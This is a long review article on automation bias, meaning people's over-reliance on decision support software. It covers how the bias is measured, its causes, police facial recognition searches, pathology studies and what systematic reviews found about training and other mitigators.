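# Automation bias in users of decision support systems, and training to counter it

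## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to use automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It affects people who use decision support systems, which are software that gives a person advice, a ranking or an alert and leaves the decision to that person. Researchers began to study it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and later turned to medicine, where software interprets heart traces and checks prescriptions. Recruiters and police officers now use similar tools.

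UK police forces search millions of custody photographs by face. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software, the safeguard against its errors is trained staff who look at every potential match. That safeguard works only if staff still judge for themselves after the software has suggested a match. Training is the usual way to get them to do this, but its value is disputed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research up to that date in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training might still reduce it. Anything that reduces the bias counts as a mitigator, whether it is training or a change to the display or procedure.

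### Commission and omission errors

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the usual definition of automation bias, which is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot could read and compare every instrument, but waiting for the alert takes less effort and is usually good enough.

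Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka distinguishes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. A commission error means acting on automated advice that is wrong. A driver makes one by following the satnav past a no-entry sign. A police officer makes one by arresting the top match in a face search, although prison records show that he was in a cell on the day of the crime. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A writer makes one by sending a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker did not mark it. A police officer makes one by dropping a witness's good lead after a face search finds no match, assuming that the suspect would have shown up.

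Mosier and Skitka define automation bias as a tendency. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) quotes a 1998 definition by Mosier and colleagues that equates it with the errors themselves. The difference matters for measurement because someone who accepts every suggestion unread makes no errors while the system is right. Counting errors therefore reveals the habit only when the system fails.

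Jovchevski and colleagues add the condition that evidence against the system's output must have been available. A driver who follows the system past a no-entry sign shows automation bias, but if the road has no sign, the driver has merely received bad advice. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. They divide the remaining errors into a weak form, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the user sees it and follows the system anyway. The two forms may well need different training, because a habit of looking for contrary evidence would help the first user but not the second, who has already seen it.

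### Complacency, under-reliance and demographic bias

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. For example, a pilot may stop scanning the instruments during a long spell on autopilot, and this can go on for hours without any error. Complacency concerns attention over time, while automation bias concerns the decision. Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as overlapping, with attention central to both, and either can lead to an omission error. An experimenter can tell them apart only by recording both what the person looked at and what they decided.

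Under-reliance, which researchers also call disuse, is the opposite error, in which users reject correct automated advice. Jovchevski and colleagues connect it with algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount software after seeing it err, even where it outperforms people. Any test of training has to count this error too, because a course that taught operators to reject every face a search returned would eliminate commission errors but make the search useless.

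News reports often use "bias" to mean demographic bias, in which software makes more errors for some groups of people than for others. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses the word this way. So does the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, which refers to "historical bias in the algorithm". Automation bias is a tendency in the user, and software that treats every group alike can still lead to it. Responding to a police inspection, the campaign group Big Brother Watch listed both the algorithm's higher risk of misidentifying people from ethnic minorities, which is demographic bias, and officers' treatment of its scores as entirely accurate, which is automation bias.

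Demographic bias and automation bias can compound each other, since demographic bias shows the operator more wrong matches from certain groups and automation bias makes the operator accept more of them. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested a similar combination in hiring. They gave 260 people online a simulated algorithm that scored job applicants, and for some participants the scores were racially biased. About 60% of those participants did not report noticing the bias when asked directly. Yet the group that saw biased scores changed more of them than the group that saw unbiased scores, so some participants seem to have corrected scores that looked wrong without recognizing the pattern.

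### Agreement, comparison and negative consultations

The simplest way to measure automation bias is to count how often people follow a system's advice when the experimenter knows it is wrong. Skitka tested this with 80 undergraduates, who flew simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six events, and these participants followed it 3.92 times on average, or about 65% of the time, with only one person never following it.

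These students guessed that the aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A trust questionnaire would therefore have made them look sceptical, but their button presses did not. Warning them that the system could err was evidently not enough, which is one reason for interest in failure-exposure training, where learners encounter real errors by the system.

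Agreement with wrong advice is an imperfect measure because some people would have given the wrong answer without any advice, so a comparison with an unaided group is needed. On six other events in Skitka's experiment, the aid failed to give a prompt when it should have. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18, so the aid caused nearly all of the omissions. The aid also improved overall performance. Across all 100 events, the aided group responded correctly to an average of 88.67 and the unaided group to 83.68. An evaluation that reported only the total score would therefore have missed the errors the aid caused.

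An earlier cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, shows how much a comparison group can change an estimate of automation bias. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so measuring only agreement with the automated checklist would have overstated the effect of automation.

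A third method compares each participant's judgement of a case before and after they see the system's advice. If a participant changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, researchers call this a negative consultation. The rate is the number of negative consultations divided by a total, but studies differ in which total they use.

As an invented example, suppose operators make 400 decisions in this way and the advice is wrong in 80 of them. In 50 of those 80, the operator's first answer is right, but in 20 of the 50 the operator switches to the wrong answer. In the other 30, the operator's first answer is wrong, and in 28 of them the final answer is also wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, every wrong final answer in these 80 decisions agrees with the advice.

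| What the researcher counts | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 negative consultations | All 400 decisions with advice | 5% |
| 20 negative consultations | The 80 decisions with wrong advice | 25% |
| 20 negative consultations | The 50 decisions with wrong advice and a correct first answer | 40% |
| 48 final answers that agree with wrong advice | The 80 decisions with wrong advice | 60% |

All four figures correctly describe the same operators. The 5% is an estimate of how often the system will spoil a good decision in everyday use, but it depends on the software as much as on the people. If the advice had been wrong half as often and the operators had behaved exactly as before, there would have been 10 reversals in 400 decisions, or 2.5%, which a careless reader might mistake for an improvement in the operators. The 40% would not have changed, so it is more useful for judging whether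 a course has changed anybody's behaviour.

### The 2026 pathology study

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied this method to pathology. Twenty-eight experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown put them under time pressure for half the images. The AI was a working model, and the researchers did not add errors to its estimates, which were highly accurate on about half the images and considerably off on the rest.

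The researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true value. Of the 560 estimates that the experts made with the AI's help, 67 had moved across the cut-off to the AI's side. In 29 of these, the change corrected a mistake, and the other 38, the negative consultations, did the reverse. The published rate of about 7% is 38 divided by all 560 estimates, and it falls within the 6–11% that an earlier review had found in other medical fields. The rate was probably at least twice as high among decisions where the AI's advice was wrong, because accurate predictions gave the experts little chance to be misled.

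By this count, more answers changed from right to wrong with the AI than from wrong to right, but the experts' average accuracy improved. Without time pressure, their estimates missed the true value by an average of 13.55 percentage points unaided and 11.74 with the AI. Both results can be true because the count includes only changes that cross the cut-off.

The cut-off also makes the reversals harder to interpret. For example, an expert might correctly estimate that an image has 20% tumour cells, see an AI estimate of 40%, and settle on 30%. This counts as a negative consultation, even though the expert did not defer blindly to the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured the AI's influence separately, by dividing the distance the expert moved from the first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's estimate. The result ranges from 0, for ignoring the advice,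 to 1, for adopting it fully; the expert in the example scores 0.5. The average in the study was 0.51. It rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, and was lower among experts with more years in the profession.

Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the time pressure of a countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. The errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.79 percentage points from the truth against 19.42 without it. This comparison is only descriptive because there were so few cases. A bigger limitation is that no group made both rounds of estimates without the AI. Pathologists are known to vary in this task, and some would have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt without advice, so the 7% rate of negative consultations may include some ordinary inconsistency.

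### How a police face search works

In retrospective facial recognition, police search a stored collection of faces for a person seen in an image from an earlier event. Live facial recognition instead compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. The main UK collection for retrospective searches is the Police National Database (PND), an intelligence database that all UK forces share and that has offered face search since 2013.

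Police run around 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a figure of 252,798 retrospective searches for 2024. *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, puts the current figure above 300,000 requests a year. It also mentions a survey of 779 Police National Database (PND) users, 13% of those eligible, which implies roughly 6,000 eligible users. Forces differ greatly in how much they search. In 2023–24 the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 PND face searches, Greater Manchester 5,290, Police Scotland 3,813 and South Wales 1,727, according to Home Office statistics published by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner.

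A search begins with the probe image, a picture of the unknown person, which may come from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. The investigator sends it to an operator, a colleague trained to run the search. A blurred or half-covered face, or a poor stored photograph, can spoil the comparison before anyone judges the result. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Scottish inspectors found a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for facial recognition searches. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that the person has no custody photograph, and an officer who treats it as strong evidence risks an omission error.

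The software turns the face into a numerical template, scores its similarity to the stored ones, and discards every face that scores below a threshold. A high threshold keeps out more lookalikes but also loses some true matches, while a low one keeps more true matches but lets in more lookalikes. Demographic bias also enters at this step, because the wrong faces that pass a given threshold may come disproportionately from certain groups. After tests in 2024 found such a disparity in the PND algorithm, police raised the threshold, and both false and successful matches fell. In November 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council lowered it again in response to feedback from forces. Wilding and Boffey report that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects.

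The remaining faces, those most similar to the probe image, form the candidate list that the operator examines. If the person in the probe image has never been in custody, every face on the list is someone else's. The Home Office's figure that over 99% of searches return the right person applies only when that person's photograph is in the collection.

The operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and decides whether any of them is the same person. Accepting a lookalike is a commission error. Rejecting the right face, perhaps because the custody photograph is ten years old, is under-reliance. The negative consultation rate suits this task poorly because an operator who has never seen the suspect has no first judgement for the software to overturn. Researchers must instead measure how often operators agree with wrong candidates, or use a comparison group.

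If the operator confirms a match, the image goes to the investigator, who should review the match and weigh it with everything else in the case before deciding what to do. The investigator can make a commission error too, perhaps more easily, since both the software and a trained colleague have already backed the match. The Home Office intends to keep this division of work in the national matching service that will replace the current one.

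Up to this point the result is intelligence, meaning information that directs further enquiries. Evidence is material that can help prove a case in court. A match from a face search does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, because the software measures how alike two images are, and in a very large collection some strangers will look alike. If one stored photograph in a million resembled the probe image closely enough to pass the threshold, a search of 19 million would return about 19 wrong faces, whether or not the right one was there.

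The Home Office therefore requires investigators to seek corroboration before they act on a match. They need to verify the match against information that does not come from the system, such as phone location data, an alibi or a witness who knows the suspect. Looking at the two photographs again adds much less, because the software picked that face for its likeness. Some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to make these further enquiries, according to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the police inspectorate's announcement of its findings on retrospective facial recognition.

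## Why people rely too much on automated advice

Researchers have offered several explanations for automation bias, and these explanations call for different kinds of training. A lecture on error rates may help people who do not know how often the software errs, but it does little for people who know and are too busy to check. Depending on the cause, a course might have to teach people more about the software, let them experience its failures, improve their ability to check its advice or motivate them to check it.

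### Saving effort

Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias as a mental shortcut suggests that people may rely too much on automated advice because it saves effort. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed experiments that fit this explanation. People whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures, but people who also had other tasks caught fewer. Researchers got the same result when they repeated the multi-task experiment with experienced pilots, and again with rarer faults.

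If people rely too much on automated advice because checking it takes effort, training has to strengthen their motivation to check or make them quicker at it. Training would probably help more with simple checks than with those that draw on many sources, a difference discussed in the systematic reviews. This explanation would be doubtful if people with one task and plenty of time made just as many errors as people who were busy or rushed. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists reversed as many correct answers without a countdown as with one, but there were too few reversals to draw a conclusion.

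### Belief that the machine knows better

People may also defer to a system because they overestimate its abilities or think it is more capable than they are. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of error. Confidence in one's own ability also matters. Lee and See describe a study in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

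The remedy here is to teach learners how often the system errs and how well they do without it. A course that only warns people may lead them to rely on the system too little, because, as Lee and See note, people who expect perfection sometimes abandon a tool when they find that it is imperfect.

If people follow a system's errors even when they know it makes mistakes, belief in its accuracy cannot be the whole cause. The students in Skitka's study followed their aid's errors even though they underestimated its accuracy, but they may still have thought it more accurate than themselves.

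### Sharing the task

People pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Someone using an automated aid may similarly treat it as a teammate and leave part of the job to it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* raises the related concern that software can weaken its users' sense of responsibility, especially if they see it as a legitimate authority.

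An experiment that Lee and See describe suggests that people share responsibility less readily with machines than with each other. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. In fact, the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' decisions to hand over control depended more on trust when they thought they were working with a machine. The researchers proposed that people feel ultimately responsible when they work with a machine but share the responsibility with a human partner. If so, loafing in a face search may be a bigger danger between the operator and the investigator, who can each assume that the other has checked, than between the operator and the software.

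Training would then have to work on motivation, by making clear who must check what. Experiments on accountability test this account, which would be weakened if people who knew that they alone would answer for a decision checked no more than others. Colleagues' habits may also matter. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population whose members can check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. One modelled intervention makes checking visible, so that people find it more attractive when influential neighbours do it. The simulation assumes this effect and doesn't show that it occurs in real people, but it suggests why the effects of training individuals might fade in an office where nobody checks.

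### Badly calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable. Trust affects how much people rely on a system, but so do workload, time and self-confidence. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Poor calibration leads to misuse when people trust the system too much and to disuse when they trust it too little.

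Users can trust a system the right amount on average and still trust it too much in particular cases. Suppose that a face search returns a wrong match for 1% of sharp probe images and 11% of blurred ones, and that one image in ten is blurred. The overall error rate is 2%. An operator who assumes that rate for every image trusts the blurred matches far too much. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also want trust to be specific, so that it follows the particular function in use and changes as conditions change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a similar standard for behaviour, that people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

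Trust also reinforces itself. People who rely on a system see it work and trust it more, so they may watch it less and miss occasional faults. People who distrust a system leave it switched off and learn nothing that could change their minds. Small differences in users' initial trust can therefore become large. Trust falls after a single fault and then recovers gradually, but people who first use a system when it is least reliable continue to trust it less even after it improves. Failure-exposure training could therefore teach people to rely on a system too little if it starts with a run of errors.

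Lee and See recommend teaching operators how reliable the system is, how it works, what it is for and how circumstances affect it. They cite a study in which such training made air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids more appropriate. For face searches, training would show operators how results get worse with poor images, ideally by having them judge examples.

Their account would fail if a course corrected people's trust in a system without changing how much they relied on it. The evidence linking trust and reliance is mixed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire measuring the tendency towards complacency, cites research in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively. But in an older experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures when the automation's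 reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling or attitude. A change in trust scores alone therefore does not show that a course has led people to rely on the system more wisely.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey combined several of these causes into one model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The model begins with what they call complacency potential, a person's tendency to give a particular system too little attention. This tendency depends on features of the system, such as how reliable and consistent it is and how much of the work it takes over, and on the person's attitude to technology and confidence in their own ability.

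This tendency is more likely to turn into a lapse when people are tired, have a heavy workload or must handle competing tasks, because these conditions can draw their attention away from the automated task. They may stop checking other sources of information, or look at them without taking in what they see. Complacency and automation bias both involve this attentional bias, which appears as complacency when people monitor a system and as automation bias when they use its advice to make a decision. Either can lead to an error when the system fails.

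The system works most of the time, and this drives the model's main feedback loop. An operator who skips a check and suffers no consequence learns that the check was unnecessary, so complacency potential rises and the next check becomes easier to skip. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, because it lowers trust and draws attention back to the task. Practice with a system that works therefore increases complacency, which explains the review's finding that simple practice does not cure it.

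Given this loop, the most promising approach to training is to give users experience of failure. The benefit should fade as uneventful cases accumulate again, so repeated exposure should work better than a single course. This part of the model would be wrong if learners who had experienced real failures checked no more than learners who had only heard a warning. The experiments on training compare these two groups. The part about attention is harder to refute because, under the model, operators can look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Researchers would therefore have to ask operators what they remembered seeing, as well as track their eyes.

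### Whether relying on a good aid is a mistake

Some of this behaviour may be sensible. Skitka's students did better overall with their imperfect aid than without it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise automated systems, objected in 2000 to researchers' notion of complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on an aviation consultancy's site, quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone with several instruments to watch cannot look at them all at once, so even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. On their view, people are complacent only if they check less often than that schedule requires, and checking more often wastes effort.

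Much of the research does not meet this standard. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency partly as checking less often than a normative rate, but notes that researchers have often measured it by the failures people missed or noticed late. A missed failure does not by itself show that the person checked too rarely.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation. When the model was applied to earlier data, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. The model's best schedule for dividing attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. In other models, checking becomes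 less worthwhile as errors become rarer, so how an operator's monitoring is judged depends partly on which losses the modeller counts.

Under-reliance can be more common than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started with the right answer. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10%. Following the systems in these cases was understandable, because agreement between advisers is normally good evidence, but it is unreliable when the advisers make the same mistake.

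### When a check is worth its cost

Checking advice is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the burden of the check. That expected loss is the chance that the advice is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the loss the error would cause. The figures below are invented. In the first case, software sends routine online reports to the right police team, and a misdirected report wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time. In the others, an investigator has a face match that an operator has confirmed and is considering an arrest. The check would take two hours of work on phone records and an alibi.

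| Case | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss from an error | Expected saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing a report | 2% | 90% | £6 | £0.11 | £2 |
| Arrest, skilled check | 2% | 90% | £20,000 | £360 | £80 |
| Arrest, unskilled check | 2% | 10% | £20,000 | £40 | £80 |
| Arrest, counting only the investigator's own loss | 2% | 90% | £200 | £3.60 | £80 |

Checking every routed report would waste nearly £2 per report. At the same error rate, a skilled check before an arrest is well worth its cost, and would remain worthwhile until fewer than about one match in 225 was wrong. The third row means that the investigator needs a better check, not that the arrest should go ahead unchecked. Training can make that check worth the time it takes.

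The last row shows how skipping a check can be rational for an employee and bad for everyone else. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of this gap. Their worker can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and can then choose how much effort, *s*, to spend on checking the result. Checking changes the worker's payoff by

(1 − *pₐ*) × φ(*s*) × [(*b* + *l*) × *p_w* − *C_w*] − *C_v*(*s*).

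Here 1 − *pₐ* is the chance that the AI is wrong, φ(*s*) is the chance that the check exposes the error, and *C_v*(*s*) is the cost of checking. The term in square brackets is the value of catching an error, which is the chance *p_w* that the worker gets the task right by hand, times the worker's gain from succeeding instead of failing, *b* + *l*, minus the cost *C_w* of redoing the task. The institution has its own, usually larger, stake in success, but the worker decides how much to check.

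Below a certain level of checking skill, this worker does best by not checking at all, even with accurate beliefs about the AI. Better checking skill usually helps the employer, but a small improvement can lead a worker to switch from doing every task by hand to giving every task to the AI, before the worker catches enough of its errors for the switch to benefit the employer. A more accurate AI can cause a similar loss if poor checkers respond by handing over work they would have done better themselves.

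Huang and colleagues illustrated the model with one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI. The AI's own output matched in 36.8%. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. Huang and colleagues inferred that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The example does little to confirm the model, because accuracy fell by only two cases and the inference assumes that the clinician handed the whole task to the AI.

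If the model describes real workers, training should improve their checking skill, and employers should give them a reason to use it. Telling workers about automation bias would change little, because by their own standards they are not making a mistake. Skitka's experiment suggests that the model is incomplete, since her students could have checked the aid against accurate gauges. A defender of the model could reply that the students had other tasks and lost little by being wrong.

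Relying on automated advice can be defended as rational only if people know roughly how often the system errs, and experience is a poor guide to that. If 2% of matches are wrong, an investigator who has handled 50 matches has about a 36% chance of having received no wrong ones. An investigator who does not check matches may receive several wrong ones and never find out.

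## What systematic reviews found

Systematic reviews have consistently found automation bias in many kinds of work, but they differ on how common it is, and their evidence that training reduces it is mixed. The evidence comes mainly from experiments, because everyday users may never find out how often a system misleads them. A systematic review gathers such studies using a planned search and stated selection rules, which makes it harder for the reviewers to favour results they like.

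### Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review of 74 studies

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the research with a focus on healthcare. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the fullest account of the review. A search of five databases covering medicine, nursing, engineering, psychology and general science produced 13,821 papers. Screening titles and abstracts left 467, of which 119 seemed worth reading in full. The final 74 included nine studies that Goddard found through other papers' references and one from a colleague.

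Goddard included only studies that showed how people used a system's output, such as whether their decisions agreed with the advice, whether they changed their answers after seeing it, whether they checked it, or what kinds of error they made. Goddard excluded papers on the technology alone, papers that reported only how patients fared, papers that compared software with people instead of studying people who used software, and experiments on group decisions.

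More than three-quarters of the studies came from healthcare or aviation. Few were designed to measure automation bias, and many reported it as a side result of testing whether a system was useful. The studies rarely reported how often the system was right, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Wrong decisions after wrong advice

Goddard found only four studies that were good enough and similar enough to combine. Each compared the errors people made when the system was wrong with the errors others made without the system. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

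The risk ratio in the table is the risk of a wrong decision with the system divided by the risk without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. The 95% interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Study | Task | Wrong with the system | Wrong without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | Heart traces | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
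| Tsai, 2003 | Heart traces | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Sowan, 2006 | Infusion orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
| Southern, 2009 | Heart traces | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
| All four | | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%, or roughly 12 extra errors in every 100 decisions. Most of the errors would have happened anyway, because the cases were hard and 42% of people got them wrong without help.

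The results of all four studies go in the same direction, but the interval around the estimate is probably too narrow because the totals count decisions rather than people. Tsai's 360 decisions came from only 30 doctors, and decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. Sowan's study is also an odd fit, because a computer-generated order is something the nurse has to check, not advice on how to check it.

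The ratio would probably be different in an easier task. Because 42% of unaided decisions were wrong, it could not have exceeded about 2.4 even if everyone had followed the wrong advice. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with the aid missed the events it failed to announce about 14 times as often as unaided students, who almost never missed an event.

Another four studies reported negative consultations, in 6%, 7%, 8% and 11% of cases. The same systems also helped users correct mistakes. In Friedman's study, which had the 6% rate, 12% of cases changed from wrong to right, so users' answers improved overall.

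In a study by Westbrook, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before using an information system and 50% afterwards. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of all cases, or about a quarter of the cases where their first answer was right. Goddard did not pool these four studies because none had a control group.

### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

In the studies Goddard reviewed, people relied on a system more when they trusted it and less when they were confident in their own judgement. Doctors assessing skin lesions, for example, were more likely to accept the software's advice when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. Goddard thought that trust might be the strongest influence when people trust a system more than its abilities justify.

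Eight papers dealt with experience, and they suggest that experience of the task and experience of the system have different effects. People with more experience of the task were generally less likely to follow wrong advice, although novices often gained most from the system overall. Experience of a particular system could make automation bias worse, because in one study people monitored the system less closely as they got used to it. A police operator usually gets better at comparing faces while also growing used to software that seems to work, so years in the job are a poor guide to how carefully the operator checks its results.

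Heavy workloads, difficult tasks and time pressure generally increased reliance on the system. In one exception, people performed better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely.

The kind of mistake the software makes also affects automation bias. Some studies of software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans found no automation bias. One explanation was that the software's false alarms looked different from the mistakes a human reader would make, so readers could easily dismiss them. Face searches lack this protection because the software picks even its wrong candidates for their likeness to the probe image.

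### Evidence for training and other mitigators

Goddard also collected evidence on what reduces over-reliance. The grades below are based on the number of studies, how consistent their results were, and whether they tested automation bias or complacency.

| Mitigator | What the studies found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fewer commission errors in one study, no effect in another; three studies on complacency were more favourable | Mixed for automation bias, moderate for complacency |
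| Accountability | Two studies found that making people answerable reduced the bias; a third found no effect, though people who felt accountable made fewer errors | Mixed |
| Explaining how the system reasons | More appropriate reliance in one study | Weak |
| Better workplace culture | One study linked misuse of a system to negative attitudes and shared norms | Very weak |
| Showing the system's confidence in each piece of advice | Better reliance in one study than with a single overall figure | Weak |
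| Giving information instead of commands | Less harm from an imperfect system in one study | Weak |
| Making advice less prominent | In one study people followed wrong advice more when it was prominent; in another, screen position did not affect complacency | Weak for automation bias, none for complacency |
| Reducing detail on the screen | More detail made people less cautious in one study | Weak |
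| Varying the system's reliability or its share of the work | People monitored the system more closely | Moderate for complacency, none for automation bias |

Goddard's discussion of training is more optimistic than is justified by this evidence. One passage calls the evidence that training improves appropriate reliance strong, but the studies listed in the review conflict. The negative result comes from a 2001 study by Mosier and colleagues, which Goddard cites through Parasuraman and Manzey, so Goddard's doubts about training and Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism rest partly on the same experiment. By contrast, *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of recruitment by Kupfer and colleagues, describes a flight simulation in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group.

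Training may reduce complacency more easily because a person who monitors a system for hours needs to know roughly how often it fails, and therefore how often to check it, which a course can teach. A person deciding whether to accept one piece of advice has to recognize when that advice is wrong, which takes skill at the task itself. Operators of retrospective face searches make this kind of decision. Staff who wait for alerts from live facial recognition do more monitoring, so the favourable results on complacency may apply better to them.

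### Single tasks and verification complexity

Aviation researchers had mostly studied people doing several things at once. Many concluded that over-reliance appears only when other tasks compete for attention, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes complacency this way. If they were right, an operator who only compared faces in a quiet office would have little risk of over-relying on the system.

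David Lyell and Enrico Coiera tested this view in a 2017 review that compared studies from healthcare with studies from human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines. They found automation bias in single tasks as well, according to Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025). Because it appeared in only some single tasks, Lyell and Coiera looked for a property of the task that might explain the difference.

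Lyell and Coiera (2017) proposed that automation bias depends on verification complexity, which is how hard it is to check that the automation is working correctly. A pilot can check a fuel warning by reading one gauge. A doctor whose prescribing software gives no warning may have to check that none of the patient's drugs interact. With two drugs there is one pair to look up, but with nine there are 36. Even though the doctor has only one task, checking the software takes so much work that relying on it becomes tempting. Multitasking can have the same effect if several easy checks add up to a hard one.

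The idea fits police work well. Police can check whether a suspect was in prison on the day of a crime by consulting one record. They have no such simple way to check whether two blurred photographs show the same person, and may need several sources to confirm it independently.

Later experiments by Lyell's group give the theory less support than might be expected. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found both omission and commission errors, but neither task complexity nor interruptions changed how often people made them. The group also examined whether mental overload caused the errors, and *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports that people who made omission errors had experienced a lower mental load than people who made none.

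That result does not necessarily refute the theory. People who skip a hard check have an easier time than people who carry it out, so a low load may be a consequence of not checking. On this reading, complexity discourages people from starting the check rather than overwhelming them partway through. The remedy would be to make the check shorter or more familiar, for example by giving users a fixed order in which to consult records, rather than simply to reduce the number of cases. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure complexity, which makes the theory difficult to test.

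### Studies of newer AI systems

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published in peer-reviewed journals between January 2015 and April 2025. Healthcare was again the largest field, with 11 studies. The experiments had 19,774 participants, but 9,000 were in a single study, in which people identified aircraft with an AI system's help. They excluded conference papers, where much research on how people use AI appears. Romeo and Conti acknowledge that their search terms missed several relevant studies, and they added others from reference lists and their own files.

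Their conclusions partly agree with Goddard's. They identified trust and task complexity as the main causes of over-reliance, and professional experience as the best protection. Confidence seemed less useful than in Goddard's review. In one study of heart traces, confidence was associated with accuracy only among cardiology specialists, while less experienced doctors could be confident and still be misled. A course that made novices more confident without improving their skill could therefore do harm.

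In the aircraft study, by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and people with extensive knowledge had the most balanced reliance. A short introduction to AI might therefore move staff from excessive caution to excessive trust. Horowitz and Kahn did not test this, because they compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone.

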